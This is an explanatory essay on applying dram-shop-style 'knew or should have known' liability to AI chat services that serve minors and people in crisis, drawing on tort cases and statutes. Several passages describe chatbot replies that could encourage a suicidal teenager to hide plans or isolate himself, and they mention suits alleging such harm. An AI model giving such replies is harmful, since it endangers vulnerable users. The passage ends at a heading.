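# "Knew or Should Have Known" Liability for AI Chat Services That Serve Minors and People in Crisis

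## What does "knew or should have known" mean, and why is it proposed for AI chat services?

"Knew or should have known" is a test in American tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. A defendant meets the test if they knew a fact, or if a reasonable person in their position would have found it out. Dram shop laws apply a similar standard to sellers of alcohol such as bars, which can be liable for harm that follows from serving a customer who was visibly drunk or plainly under age.

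In a service such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of writing) generates a reply to whatever the user types. The provider, the company that offers the service to the public, therefore processes every word the user writes, yet it may owe special care only to users it "knows" to be minors. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on chatbots capable of acting as companions, requires some protections, such as reminders to take a break, only for users the provider "knows" to be under 18. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) notes that the statute gives no further guidance on when a provider knows this. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises companies to decide in advance what to do about a user whose chat history contains clear signs of her age.

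Many users are minors. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. Much of this use is ordinary. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, an autumn 2025 survey of US teenagers, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice.

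People in crisis use the same services. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). That was about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

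### Negligence

The test is used mainly in negligence law. A plaintiff suing a provider for negligence must prove four elements: that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable provider would have, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

What the provider knew matters most to duty and breach. A judgment in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text, states that a defendant is generally not liable for an injury it could not reasonably have foreseen, or for conduct that was reasonable given what it could anticipate. Duty and breach are still separate questions. Open Casebook's *Duty* describes a hypothetical defendant who concedes that it behaved unreasonably but argues that the plaintiff has no case because it owed her no duty. That argument is powerful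 because a judge can accept it early, before the two sides have gathered much evidence.

A knowledge test can get such a case to a jury. In *Barsness v. General Diesel & Equipment Co* (North Dakota Supreme Court, 1986), an equipment company had leased a crane to a church that was putting up a building. The church's superintendent, who had little experience with cranes, attached a basket to it badly, and a labourer fell about 35 feet. The trial judge dismissed the claim on the ground that nobody could have foreseen this misuse. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a jury must settle any disputed fact on which the duty depends, such as what the company knew about the operator, and that the injured man did not have to show that the company foresaw the exact accident. For the same reason, a chat provider facing a "should have known" rule could expect more of its cases to reach a jury.

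### The ladder of knowledge tests

Lawyers use several tests of knowledge, and which one applies often decides the case. The tests can be ordered from hardest to easiest for a plaintiff to satisfy, and one example can illustrate them all. A user gave her age as 21 when she signed up, but during a chat she writes that she has ninth-grade homework due tomorrow. American ninth-graders are usually 14 or 15.

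**Actual knowledge** means that the provider is in fact aware that the user is a minor. For example, an employee reviewing the chat might read the remark, conclude that the user is about 14, and leave her account on its adult settings. According to *The State of Lawyer Knowledge*, an article on the professional rules for lawyers, a person cannot disprove knowledge merely by insisting, even sincerely, that he did not believe the fact, because a tribunal can infer knowledge from the circumstances. Under the most accepted view, an actual-knowledge standard mainly excludes a duty to inquire. The hard case for a chat service is one in which only software processes the remark and no employee ever reads it. SB 243 says only "knows", which leaves open whether a company knows whatever is on its servers.

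**Wilful blindness** means deliberately avoiding a fact one believes is probably true. The US Supreme Court set out the test in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). Proof of both can substitute for proof of actual knowledge. In the homework example, safety staff tell a product manager that remarks about ninth grade nearly always come from children. The manager believes them and orders the team to stop tagging accounts with such remarks, so that no list of those accounts will exist.

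Carelessness is not enough for wilful blindness, as the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit explained in *Hard Rock Café Licensing Corp. v. Concession Services* (1992). A trader had sold counterfeit T-shirts at a flea market, and the trademark's owner sued the market's operator. The market's manager had seen the shirts, which were cheap and had cut labels. He testified that he never asked traders whether their goods were counterfeit because they were sure to lie. The judges thought one might infer that he suspected the truth and chose not to look, although they called the evidence thin. They sent the case back because the trial judge had found only that the operator failed to take precautions. A chat provider that does not ask users' ages because children would lie is making a similar excuse.

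**Reason to know** is easier for the plaintiff to prove, since she doesn't have to show what the provider believed. The standard definition is in section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often cite. The Michigan Court of Appeals quotes it in full in *Buschlen v Ford Motor Co* (1981). A defendant has reason to know a fact if it has "information from which a person of reasonable intelligence" would infer that the fact exists, or would act on the assumption that it does. The defendant must already have that information. In the flea-market case, the Seventh Circuit read section 12 to mean that the operator had to understand what a reasonably prudent person would understand, but had no duty to seek out violations.

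Suppose the service has stored "ninth grade" in the profile of the girl with the homework and uses it to match its explanations to her level. Nobody at the company has concluded that she is a minor, but a reasonable person who had that profile probably would. That inference can be wrong, since a parent, a tutor or an adult finishing school could type the same words, and she gave her age as 21. A second sign, such as a mention of her fifteenth birthday, would make the plaintiff's case much stronger.

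**Should have known**, which lawyers also call constructive knowledge, covers facts the defendant did not know. Under the second part of section 12, a person should know a fact if a reasonable person "would ascertain the fact in question in the performance of his duty to another". This definition presupposes a duty to find out. CLM's *Unfair Standard?*, an article on claims against schools over dangerous teachers, makes the same distinction: "should have known" includes whatever further investigation would have uncovered, while "reason to know" depends on what the school already knew and what a reasonable person would infer from it. In a variation on the homework example, the service keeps no profile, the remark goes unnoticed in a long chat, and the provider has no system that looks for signs of age. The provider is liable under this test if a reasonable provider would have had such a system,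 or would have asked her a follow-up question, and so would have learned that she was 14.

People disagree about how much a reasonable provider would check, and evidence about the chat alone cannot settle the question. *Should have known*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that a person should have known something when others were entitled to expect her to know it, and that this can be true even if her evidence gave her no way of knowing. On that view, what a chat provider should have known depends largely on what the public is entitled to expect it to look for. The public has had only a few years to form such expectations of chat services.

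**Liability without regard to knowledge** is the last standard. Under it, the provider would be liable to the girl even if she had never mentioned school and had passed an age check with her older sister's passport. The trademark owner in the flea-market case asked for a rule of this type, borrowed from copyright law. Under the copyright rule, a defendant can be liable for another's infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the activity and a direct financial interest in it. The Seventh Circuit refused to extend that rule to trademarks.

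Courts do not always keep "should have known" distinct from "reason to know." In one Michigan case, a worker lost his left hand in a press fitted with a die, a shaping tool, that Ford had supplied to his employer. In 1981 the appeals court held that "reason to know" was the correct test, found that the evidence satisfied it, and upheld a verdict of $414,000. The state's Supreme Court vacated that judgment in light of another case, in which it had chosen "knew or should have known" instead. The new test was nominally easier for the worker to meet, but the Supreme Court had defined it to require "peculiarities" of the person supplied that were enough to put the supplier on notice, and the worker lost. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' decision in *Buschlen v Ford Motor Co* (1982), his evidence showed only that Ford would have discovered the danger if it had inquired, and Ford had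 no duty to inquire. Courts could interpret a chatbot law just as narrowly if it used the words "should have known" without defining them.

### Three things a provider might know

The ladder describes how well a provider must know something, but not what it must know. In disputes over chat services, there are at least three possibilities.

A provider may know that minors and people in crisis are among its users, and this is easy to prove. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, and surveys of teenagers are public. But an estimate can come from a sample of conversations, so OpenAI's figure of more than a million people a week does not prove that the company identified each of them.

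The provider may also know that a particular user is a minor or in crisis. The nearest established rule is negligent entrustment, described in section 390 of the Restatement, which the Supreme Court of North Dakota applied to the crane. A supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that the person receiving a thing is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The crane company pointed to a clause in its lease that allowed only experienced operators to use the machine. The court reasoned that the company did not usually include such a clause, so a jury could infer that it had doubts about this operator. Terms of service that bar children would be weaker evidence of doubt, because they apply to every user. But they also would not prove that the provider had no reason to know that a particular user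 was a child.

Finally, a provider may know that a given reply is dangerous to the user who receives it. Section 388 of the Restatement, which the same court also applied, concerns a supplier who knows or has reason to know that the thing itself is likely to be dangerous for its intended use. Unlike a crane, whose dangers exist before it leaves the yard, a chat reply does not exist until the model generates it, and the same reply may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Advice to keep something from one's family might suit an adult planning a surprise party but do great harm to a 14-year-old who has been writing about suicide. OpenAI accepts the general point in its account of sensitive conversations, explaining that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

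A system can also process a message without understanding it. Providers use classifiers, models that score a message or conversation for some property, to decide when to block a reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that content the company should have blocked sometimes got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. Under an actual-knowledge test, such an error helps the provider because nobody became aware of the danger. A court applying "should have known" would have to decide whether a reasonable provider's classifier would have made the same mistake.

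A plaintiff may therefore be able to prove a different level of knowledge for each fact. In the version of the homework example with the stored profile, the provider has actual knowledge that it serves children and reason to know that this user is one, but it may still not know that tonight's reply could hurt her.

### The case for applying it to chat services

One argument for a "should have known" test is that an actual-knowledge test discourages providers from looking for minors. If a provider owes extra care only to the minors it knows about, and has no duty to inquire, then each effort to find them adds to its obligations, and a company that looks carefully is worse off in court than one that does not look. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only those who suspect the truth and take steps to avoid confirming it. A "should have known" test removes the advantage of not looking, but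 it also requires providers to examine adults' conversations in order to find the children.

Advocates also argue that existing law acts too late. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) notes that negligence and product liability suits provide a remedy only after the harm. She wants Congress to pass a statutory duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same demand in *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), and adds that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It cites Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims that its products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides. Nonnecke is a policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the two pieces represent one organisation's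 position. She responds to critics worried about small companies that the standard is reasonableness, and that courts are unlikely to expect as much of a start-up as of the largest firms.

The duty these advocates want covers harm to minors in general, whereas a bartender's liability depends on the particular customer being served. A provider would owe the duty as soon as it could foresee that minors would use its product, which any large provider can. Nobody would have to prove what the provider knew about a particular child. But a provider that cannot tell children from adults can protect children only by giving every user the service it considers safe for a 14-year-old, so it would still have to work out which users are children if it wanted to offer adults anything more.

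## How does the rule for bars work, and what has it achieved?

For a long time, what a bar knew about its customer hardly mattered in American courts. Under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, a seller of alcohol owed nothing to people injured by a drunk customer. The Supreme Court of California later quoted the reasoning behind that rule, that the "proximate cause" of the injury was the "voluntary consumption" of liquor, not its sale. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

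Some legislatures went to the other extreme with civil damage acts, also called dram shop acts, many of which made the seller liable regardless of what he knew. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1854 that made anyone who wrongfully supplied alcohol to a minor responsible for the injuries that followed. New Jersey had a similar law during Prohibition, with punitive damages, and repealed it in 1934. In the 1950s a victim's chance of winning depended heavily on the state, because most courts dismissed the claim where no such act was in force.

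### From no liability to "knew or should have known"

The Supreme Court of New Jersey took a position between these extremes in *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959). One night in November 1957, four taverns in Newark served Robert Nichols, who was about 18 and too young to buy alcohol. He left the last one at about two in the morning. Within twenty minutes his car hit another, and its driver, Arthur Rappaport, died of his injuries. The trial judge dismissed the estate's claim against the taverns because New Jersey law recognised no such liability. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed him and sent the case for trial.

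The court applied ordinary negligence law, under which a person can be negligent by creating a situation in which somebody else will predictably do something dangerous. State law banned sales to minors, and a regulation banned service to anyone "actually or apparently intoxicated". The judges read both rules as protecting the public as well as the drinker. Because people commonly drove to and from taverns, a tavern keeper ought to foresee that a drunk or under-age customer might cause a crash. Since the crash was foreseeable, the driver's own carelessness did not break the chain of causation, and a jury could find that the sale was a substantial factor in the death.

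Courts had already applied similar reasoning to other dangerous things. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Minnesota allowed a claim against a man who sold cartridges and lent a rifle to a minor, who then accidentally shot someone. The negligent entrustment rule that governed the crane in North Dakota is based on the same idea.

The tavern keepers objected that liability would place an "inconceivable" burden on them. The judges replied that a licensee could always meet the duty by taking due care, and that the claim covered only unlawful and negligent sales. A tavern that served a minor could still defend itself by showing that it had acted prudently and did not know or "have reason to believe" that the customer was underage. The opinion uses both "should know" and "reason to believe" without distinguishing them, so it leaves open how far a tavern had to investigate.

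### California's retreat

California followed in 1971, when its Supreme Court held in *Vesely v. Sager* that a seller could be liable for serving an obviously drunk customer who then injured someone else. The court later said that *Vesely* had dismissed the old rule about proximate cause as "patently unsound".

Two more decisions extended liability further, as the Supreme Court of California recounts in *Ennabe v. Manosa* (2014). The first, in 1976, extended it to a Nevada casino company whose customer had driven home to California drunk and injured another Californian. The second, in 1978, extended it to private hosts who served an obviously drunk guest, knowing that the guest meant to drive.

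The legislature reversed all three decisions within the year. It named them in the statute and restored the reasoning the judges had rejected, that drinking alcohol, rather than supplying it, is the proximate cause of injuries a drunk person inflicts.

Lawmakers kept a single exception, for sellers who serve an obviously drunk minor. A bar is therefore not liable for selling to a sober 17-year-old or for continuing to serve a staggering adult. At first the exception applied only to licensed sellers, which left unlicensed sellers better protected. The state's judges noted this oddity when they upheld the law in 1981, and the legislature corrected it in 1986.

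In *Ennabe*, Jessica Manosa held a party at which a doorman charged uninvited guests a few dollars to enter and drink. One of them, an under-age guest who was visibly drunk when he arrived, later drove over and killed another guest, Andrew Ennabe. The court held that a jury could treat the entrance fee as a sale of alcohol, which would make Manosa potentially liable, though she would have been immune if she had given the drinks away.

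### The statutes of New Jersey, Texas and Florida

Other legislatures also replaced or restricted the judges' rule, but they disagreed about how much a bar must know. The table compares their tests with California's.

| State | Drunk adult customer | Under-age customer |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Bar liable if the customer was "visibly intoxicated" | Bar liable if the server "knew, or reasonably should have known" that the customer was a minor |
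| Texas | Bar liable if it was "apparent to the provider" that the customer was "obviously intoxicated" and a clear danger | Same test for customers aged 18 to 20; adults who knowingly serve someone under 18 face a separate rule |
| Florida | Bar not liable, unless it "knowingly" served a person "habitually addicted" to alcohol | Bar liable if it sold "willfully and unlawfully" |
| California | Bar not liable | Bar liable if the minor was already "obviously intoxicated" |

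New Jersey's 1987 law sets separate tests for minors and drunk customers, where *Rappaport* had applied one test to both. *Conditions for recovery of damages* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023) makes a server negligent "only" in the two situations in the table. The "should have known" test still applies to minors. For drunk customers, the test is now visible intoxication, which *Definitions* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023) describes as intoxication accompanied by "a perceptible act or series of acts" that give clear signs of it. A bar is therefore not negligent for serving a drunk customer who showed no sign of intoxication, even if it could have worked out from his bill that he was drunk.

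The separate test for minors makes a bar liable for serving a sober 19-year-old who later causes harm. New Jersey Courts' *Tavern Keepers Serving Minors and Intoxicated Persons* (2010), a model instruction for judges to read to juries, calls this a "heightened duty". It explains that the legislature considered minors, as a group, less likely than adults to drink responsibly and more likely to become drunk and endanger others.

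Texas had a "should have known" rule for only a few days. In June 1987 its Supreme Court abandoned common-law immunity and held that a bar could be liable if it knew or should have known that a customer was drunk. The legislature passed the Texas Dram Shop Act the same week. The Texas Alcoholic Beverage Code's *Civil Liabilities for Serving Beverages* requires that it was apparent to the provider, at the time of service, that the customer was obviously drunk "to the extent that he presented a clear danger to himself and others". The act is the only basis for a claim over serving anyone aged 18 or older. The code defines a minor as a person under 21, so a bar that serves a sober 19-year-old may commit a crime without becoming liable under the act for a crash he causes.

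Florida's 1980 statute, *Liability for injury or damage resulting from intoxication* (Florida Statutes, 2025), mainly protects sellers. It exempts anyone who serves an adult from liability, however drunk the adult is, unless the server knows the adult is habitually addicted to alcohol. For minors the sale must be wilful, so on the statute's wording a careless failure to ask for identification would not be enough. Florida's test comes close to requiring actual knowledge. Of the four tests, only New Jersey's rule for minors clearly extends to what a server should have found out.

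Sources differ on how many states hold bars liable in some form. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported 44 states and the District of Columbia as of January 2009. The Texas Tribune's *When is a business to blame for over-serving* (2025) counted 42 states, plus the District of Columbia, with laws similar to Texas's. These totals are a poor guide to how easily an injured person can win, as Florida's statute shows.

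### Why staff look at the customer for drunkenness and at a document for age

The two halves of New Jersey's test match the evidence a bartender can obtain. No document shows whether a customer is drunk. Drunkenness changes over an evening and differs between people who have drunk the same amount, and a customer may have started drinking somewhere else. A bartender cannot test a customer's blood, and a drunk customer's account of his own condition is unreliable. The bartender is, however, already close enough to observe the customer's speech, balance and behaviour.

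Nobody can reliably tell a 20-year-old from a 21-year-old by looking, but a customer's age does not change during the evening, and a seller can check it in a few seconds on a government-issued ID. A rule that makes the seller responsible for what he should have known about age therefore gives him a small, definite task. A similar rule for drunkenness would leave unclear how much more a busy bartender should do, such as counting drinks or asking the customer where he has been.

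In Texas, it is an offence to sell alcohol to a minor "with criminal negligence", meaning a gross failure to notice an obvious risk. Under the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Code's *Provisions Relating to Age*, a seller does not commit this offence if the minor shows apparently valid identification. The identification must appear to come from a government agency, purport to show that the holder is at least 21, and have a photograph and description consistent with the minor's appearance. The seller doesn't have to detect a good forgery, but can't rely on the customer's word alone. A minor who lies to a seller about his age also commits an offence.

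The seller also loses this protection if he scans the card and the data show that it is invalid, which is sensible because he then has direct evidence. But a seller who never uses a scanner can keep a defence that a more careful seller would lose. This is a small version of the incentive not to look described in the previous section.

This defence applies to the criminal offence. In a civil case under a "should have known" rule, a careful check would be evidence that the server behaved reasonably. *Rappaport* left taverns free to make that argument.

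A bar can have a duty to stop serving a customer before he looks drunk if its staff know from earlier visits that he has a drinking problem. New Jersey's model instruction cites a state Supreme Court decision under which staff who know that a patron is an alcoholic may have to stop serving him well before he is visibly drunk. Florida's exception for habitual addiction is a narrower rule of the same kind.

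### Proving what the server could see

By the time a case reaches court, the bar may have no record of how drunk the customer looked, so lawyers have to reconstruct his appearance from witnesses, any video, and a blood test the police took later.

Nasar Khan visited Cadot Restaurant in Dallas on the evening of 29 November 2018. Just after midnight he drove into the back of Barrie Myers's vehicle, which rolled several times, and Myers was seriously hurt. A blood sample taken from Khan at 3:06 a.m. showed an alcohol level of 0.139, above the legal limit of 0.08. The bartender thought a person would need about eight drinks to reach that level, and Myers's expert estimated between ten and nineteen. In *Raoger Corporation v. Barrie Myers*, the Supreme Court of Texas held in April 2025 that this was not enough evidence to go to a jury.

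No witness described a man who looked drunk. Khan testified that he had walked and talked normally, Jones and the restaurant's owner agreed, and the bartender could not remember the evening. Khan conceded that the server should have noticed, and the bartender and a police officer accepted that someone with such a blood result would have shown signs. But the court treated these statements as inferences from the blood test. The test supported a conclusion about how much he drank, but a conclusion about how he looked at the restaurant required a further inference that no witness supported.

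The court explained what evidence would have filled the gap. An expert could testify that a person with that blood alcohol level and the customer's tolerance would have shown obvious signs of intoxication at the bar. If a witness had also seen such signs immediately after the customer left, a jury might reasonably infer that staff had seen them too. The later the witness saw the customer, the weaker that inference becomes. In an earlier Texas case that the plaintiff won, several people had seen the customer stumble and slur his words at the bar, one companion said his condition was obvious to anyone there, and another offered to pay for a taxi. Clear video from inside the bar would be stronger evidence still, because a jury could see what the staff saw.

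*Raoger* also limits the use of a bar's own sales records. The judges said that even undisputed proof that a customer drank an "outrageous" amount at the bar would not be enough on its own, because the test concerns his appearance. The amount served is often the one fact that a bar records accurately, but a bar can know exactly how much it sold to someone and still not be liable if he did not appear drunk.

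Khan's case also shows how hard drunkenness can be to recognise. The police officer who met him at the scene found his speech and walk normal and did not initially suspect him. A smell of alcohol alerted the police, and an eye-movement test at about 1 a.m. then detected signs of intoxication. A trained officer investigating a crash had more reason to look for such signs than a bartender serving a late table. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it supports the defence's usual argument that someone with a high blood alcohol reading can behave normally.

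Strict proof is hard for victims to obtain, however. The witnesses to a customer's appearance are usually his friends and the people who served him, and the staff have reason to remember him as sober. A stranger injured in another car never saw him in the bar. The Texas judges acknowledged that the legislature had set a high standard and said their task was to enforce it.

### Whether the drinker can sue

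Most of these cases concern strangers whom the customer injured. Claims by customers for their own injuries are harder to decide, because the customer chose to drink. New Jersey common law allowed such claims, and in 1966 the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied the "knew or should have known" test to a family's claim over harm to the patron himself. The family relied on the same unlawful service that an injured stranger could have sued over.

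Under New Jersey's current model jury instruction, the jury assigns the customer and the bar each a percentage of the fault, and the bar pays no more than its share of the damages. The customer is responsible for getting drunk. His decision to drive is attributed to the bar, because the law ordinarily presumes that a visibly drunk person can no longer judge whether he is fit to drive. That presumption did not apply to a bartender who had served herself on duty, because her training equipped her to recognise the danger, and it does not apply to a customer who assaults somebody.

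Texas also allows the drinker to sue, and its courts divide responsibility between the parties. California courts once allowed such suits. A bartender there knew that a customer had turned 21 that day and served him many strong drinks in less than an hour and a half. The man died the next day, leaving two small children. The trial judge ended the case because the customer had contributed to his own death, but the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. Since 1978 an adult in his position has had no claim in California, although an obviously drunk minor may still have one.

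### The Texas safe harbour for trained staff

Texas lets employers avoid liability in a way that its Supreme Court, in 2008, believed to be unique among the states. An employee's unlawful service does not count against the employer if the employer requires staff to attend a state-approved seller training programme, the employee attended it, and the employer has not "directly or indirectly encouraged" the violation.

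The court first interpreted this provision in *20801, Inc. v. John L. Parker*. John Parker attended the opening night of a pool hall in Harris County, where he said staff gave him between ten and fifteen free drinks. He suffered serious brain injuries when a customer he had quarrelled with punched him in the car park. Both sides accepted that the pool hall had trained its staff, so the dispute was about encouragement.

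The judges divided the burden of proof. An employer must prove that it required training and that the employee attended. The injured person must then prove that the employer encouraged over-service, because an employer would find it almost impossible to prove that it had never done so in any way.

The pool hall also argued that only knowing encouragement should count, but the judges held that negligence is enough. In their examples, a manager might serve obviously drunk customers himself, fail to discipline staff who do so, or set a minimum sales quota so high that staff can meet it only by over-serving. An employer does not have to show that it enforced its policy on the night of the injury. Requiring perfect enforcement would have made the defence useless, because a bar needs it only when something has gone wrong.

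Parker had no evidence yet that anyone in charge had served him after he became obviously drunk, but the court gave him a chance to look for some because the test was new. It also noted that the safe harbour would not apply if a sufficiently senior manager had over-served him, because that manager would have been acting as the company itself.

The provision gives bars a reason to train people, and training is easy to verify afterwards. Its weakness is that a server can attend the training, get a certificate and still have poor judgement behind a bar. If the defence succeeds, the employer escapes liability even when the trained server made an obvious mistake. The negligence test for encouragement limits that effect, but to use it an injured person has to learn about the business's sales targets and staff discipline.

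### The effect on road deaths and drinking

The best-known evidence on whether liability prevents harm is a review by the Community Preventive Services Task Force (2010), an expert panel appointed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The review covered eleven studies relating state dram shop liability to road deaths, alcohol consumption and other harms, and the panel called the evidence strong. Six of the studies measured alcohol-related road deaths, and the CDC reports a median reduction of 6.4% where liability was greater, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. In a state with 500 such deaths a year, the median would mean about 32 fewer deaths, with a range of about 19 to 57.

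The estimates all point the same way, which is reassuring, but the studies were observational. A state that makes bars liable may also be tightening its drink-driving laws or policing them harder, which would reduce deaths too. Road deaths are also only one of the harms at issue. And because the estimates measure the effect of liability overall, not whether New Jersey's "should have known" test for minors works any better than a rule limited to obvious drunkenness, they are little help to a legislature choosing between knowledge tests.

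According to a 2013 study described by Medical Xpress (2013), states gradually weakened dram shop liability between 1989 and 2011 by raising the standard of proof or capping damages. If liability works because bars fear losing lawsuits, its effect should shrink as lawsuits become harder to win, so the 6.4% figure may overstate the effect of today's weaker laws.

Regulators can also enforce the ban on serving drunk customers without waiting for anyone to be hurt. The Task Force's review found too little research to judge this approach. Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues (2018) later studied it in New Mexico in *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments*, using a state health survey to compare binge drinkers before and after stricter enforcement. Among binge drinkers who drank in licensed places such as bars, the proportion who had eight or more drinks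 on one occasion fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. Among those who drank in unlicensed places such as homes, the proportion hardly changed.

That comparison makes it less likely that New Mexicans were simply drinking less everywhere. After adjustment, the odds of drinking so much in a bar were 60% lower, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 10% to 80% lower. *A systematic review of interventions that impact alcohol and other drug-related harms*, which covers research in licensed entertainment settings, rated the study's quality as moderate. The study measured how much people drank, not crashes.

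In New Mexico, the proportion of people whom bars served very large amounts fell by almost half within a few years. It is more plausible that many servers could already tell when a customer had had enough, or could count his drinks, but had lacked a reason to refuse him, than that they became twice as good at recognising drunkenness in that time. Bars may also have made changes that needed no judgement about individuals, such as ending cheap-drink promotions, and a survey of drinkers cannot separate these explanations.

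## How far does the comparison with a bar hold for an AI chat service?

Unlike a bartender, a chat provider can't see its customers, though it often holds a fuller record of them than a bar does. A bartender also knows that another drink will make a drunk person worse, whereas a chat provider's next reply may help a troubled user.

### What each can observe

The crash victim who lost a case against a Dallas restaurant in 2025 had the driver's blood test but no witness who remembered the driver looking drunk. A chat service can store the whole conversation, so a court could read everything the user typed before the disputed reply. Users also type things that few customers tell a bartender, such as their year at school or that they have been thinking about suicide. Software can check each message as it arrives, while a busy bartender sees each customer only occasionally.

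The bartender has the advantage in other ways. He can see that a 12-year-old is a child, whereas a provider has to infer age and mood from words that often aren't about the user. A novelist may write for hours in the voice of a 15-year-old, a student may ask about suicide for an essay on *Hamlet*, and someone who types that an exam is killing him is almost certainly joking. Bars rarely have this problem, since few customers pretend to be drunk. A provider can also miss real danger, because a user may describe it as something that is happening to a character.

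Shared accounts and devices cause a different error. Sewell Setzer was a 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI after his suicide. When his parents took away his phone, he tried to reach the service through his mother's Kindle and work computer, according to The Dispatch. A provider that judged age by the device might have taken him for an adult.

### How long the contact lasts and how many people it covers

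A bartender usually sees a customer for an evening, but a chat service may have the same user for years. Florida's rule on habitual drinkers shows how repeated contact can prove knowledge. In 1991 the state's Supreme Court held that serving a customer many drinks on one occasion does not by itself show that the seller knew the customer was a habitual drunkard. Serving the customer heavily on many occasions is evidence that a jury may consider, as the law firm Tyson & Mendes explains. By the same reasoning, weeks of dark remarks would be much stronger evidence of what a chat provider knew than a single remark.

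Memory of past chats is more useful for identifying minors than for identifying people in crisis. A girl who mentions that she is 14 will still be a minor three years later, so a provider that stores the remark can keep relying on it. A crisis may pass within days, and a warning sign stored in the spring may be wrong by the autumn. Some users also start a new account or move to another service, much as Robert Nichols drank at four taverns in one night.

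Bars and chat services differ even more in the number of people they serve. Suppose that bar staff and a chat service's classifier each wrongly flagged one person in a thousand every week. A bar with 500 weekly customers would make that mistake about once a fortnight, but ChatGPT, with more than 900 million weekly users, would make it about 900,000 times a week. If an employee spent five minutes on each case, OpenAI would need nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers for the false alarms alone. That would be expensive, though not obviously beyond a company of its size. Scale also has an advantage, because a provider can correct a fault for all its users at once, while a chain of bars has to retrain all its staff.

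### Who is harmed and what refusal costs

Dram shop law protects strangers most, such as a driver hit by a drunk customer. In the chatbot cases the injured person is usually the user, who, like a drinker suing the bar, has a weaker claim. Claims over a suicide are harder still to win. In a case about a student's death, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2018) stated the traditional rule that in general nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide, or to rescue someone from a danger he did not create.

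That rule protects bystanders, and a provider is not always a bystander. If a family complains that the service failed to call for help, the provider can invoke the rule. If they complain that a reply encouraged their son to hide his plans, they can argue that the provider helped create the danger by supplying the words. The provider might answer that the user chose to act on the reply. The family could respond by analogy to New Jersey's presumption about visibly drunk customers who decide to drive, since a child, or an adult in acute distress, may be just as poorly placed to judge a chatbot's advice.

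A bar that refuses to serve a drunk customer denies him a drink that he is better off without. But a user in crisis who loses access to a chat service at three in the morning may have nobody else he is willing to talk to. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about drugs, the user may ask a forum or a friend who knows less, though nobody appears to have measured how often that happens. A minor who loses access also loses help with schoolwork.

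### Why the test has to attach to the reply

The main objection to the comparison is that alcohol has a predictable effect, while the effect of a chat service's reply depends on what it says. Each further drink raises the level of alcohol in a drunk customer's blood, so a legislature can prohibit the sale whatever the drink is. The same chat service can send a suicidal user a reply that encourages him to call a friend or one that convinces him his friends don't care.

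If a provider were liable merely for serving a user in crisis, its safest course would be to cut off everyone who showed signs of distress. Liability therefore has to depend on the reply. A provider would be at fault if it had the required knowledge that a user was a minor or in crisis, and gave a reply that a reasonable provider would not have given to such a person.

Clark (2026), in *Digital Dram Shops and Intoxicating Algorithms*, proposes a version that depends more on the service itself. Clark argues that digital platforms, like bars, gain when people stay longer and consume more, and that dram shop law would let courts require platforms to monitor consumption. Platforms do have that incentive, which resembles the sales quotas that can make a Texas bar lose its safe harbour. But the proposal relies on consumption more than dram shop law does. As the Dallas restaurant case showed, proof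 of how much a customer drank is not enough to establish liability in Texas. Heavy use of a chatbot is also ambiguous, since a student might spend four hours on it revising for an exam.

A bartender only has to stop serving, but if the test applies to the reply, a provider has to decide what a good reply would be. Judges have found standards of this kind hard to state. In 1988, the Supreme Court of California decided *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, a case about a young man who killed himself after pastors at his church had counselled him. Four experts testified on how a counsellor should treat a suicidal person, and the court found their standards vague and dependent on each counsellor's preferences.

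Causation is also harder to prove. Doctors can measure the effect of alcohol on the body, but a family would have to show that particular replies, among perhaps thousands, contributed to a death. Sometimes no single reply is bad and the harm comes from months of replies that encouraged a lonely user to confide in nobody else, so a court would have to judge the replies together.

Some replies to minors are closer to alcohol, in that a law could ban them outright once the provider knows the user's age. For example, a provider has no good reason to offer sexual role-play to a 13-year-old, however carefully the model words it. Banning a whole subject is riskier for users in crisis, because a conversation about suicide may be what they need.

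### Negligent entrustment and the user who is a child

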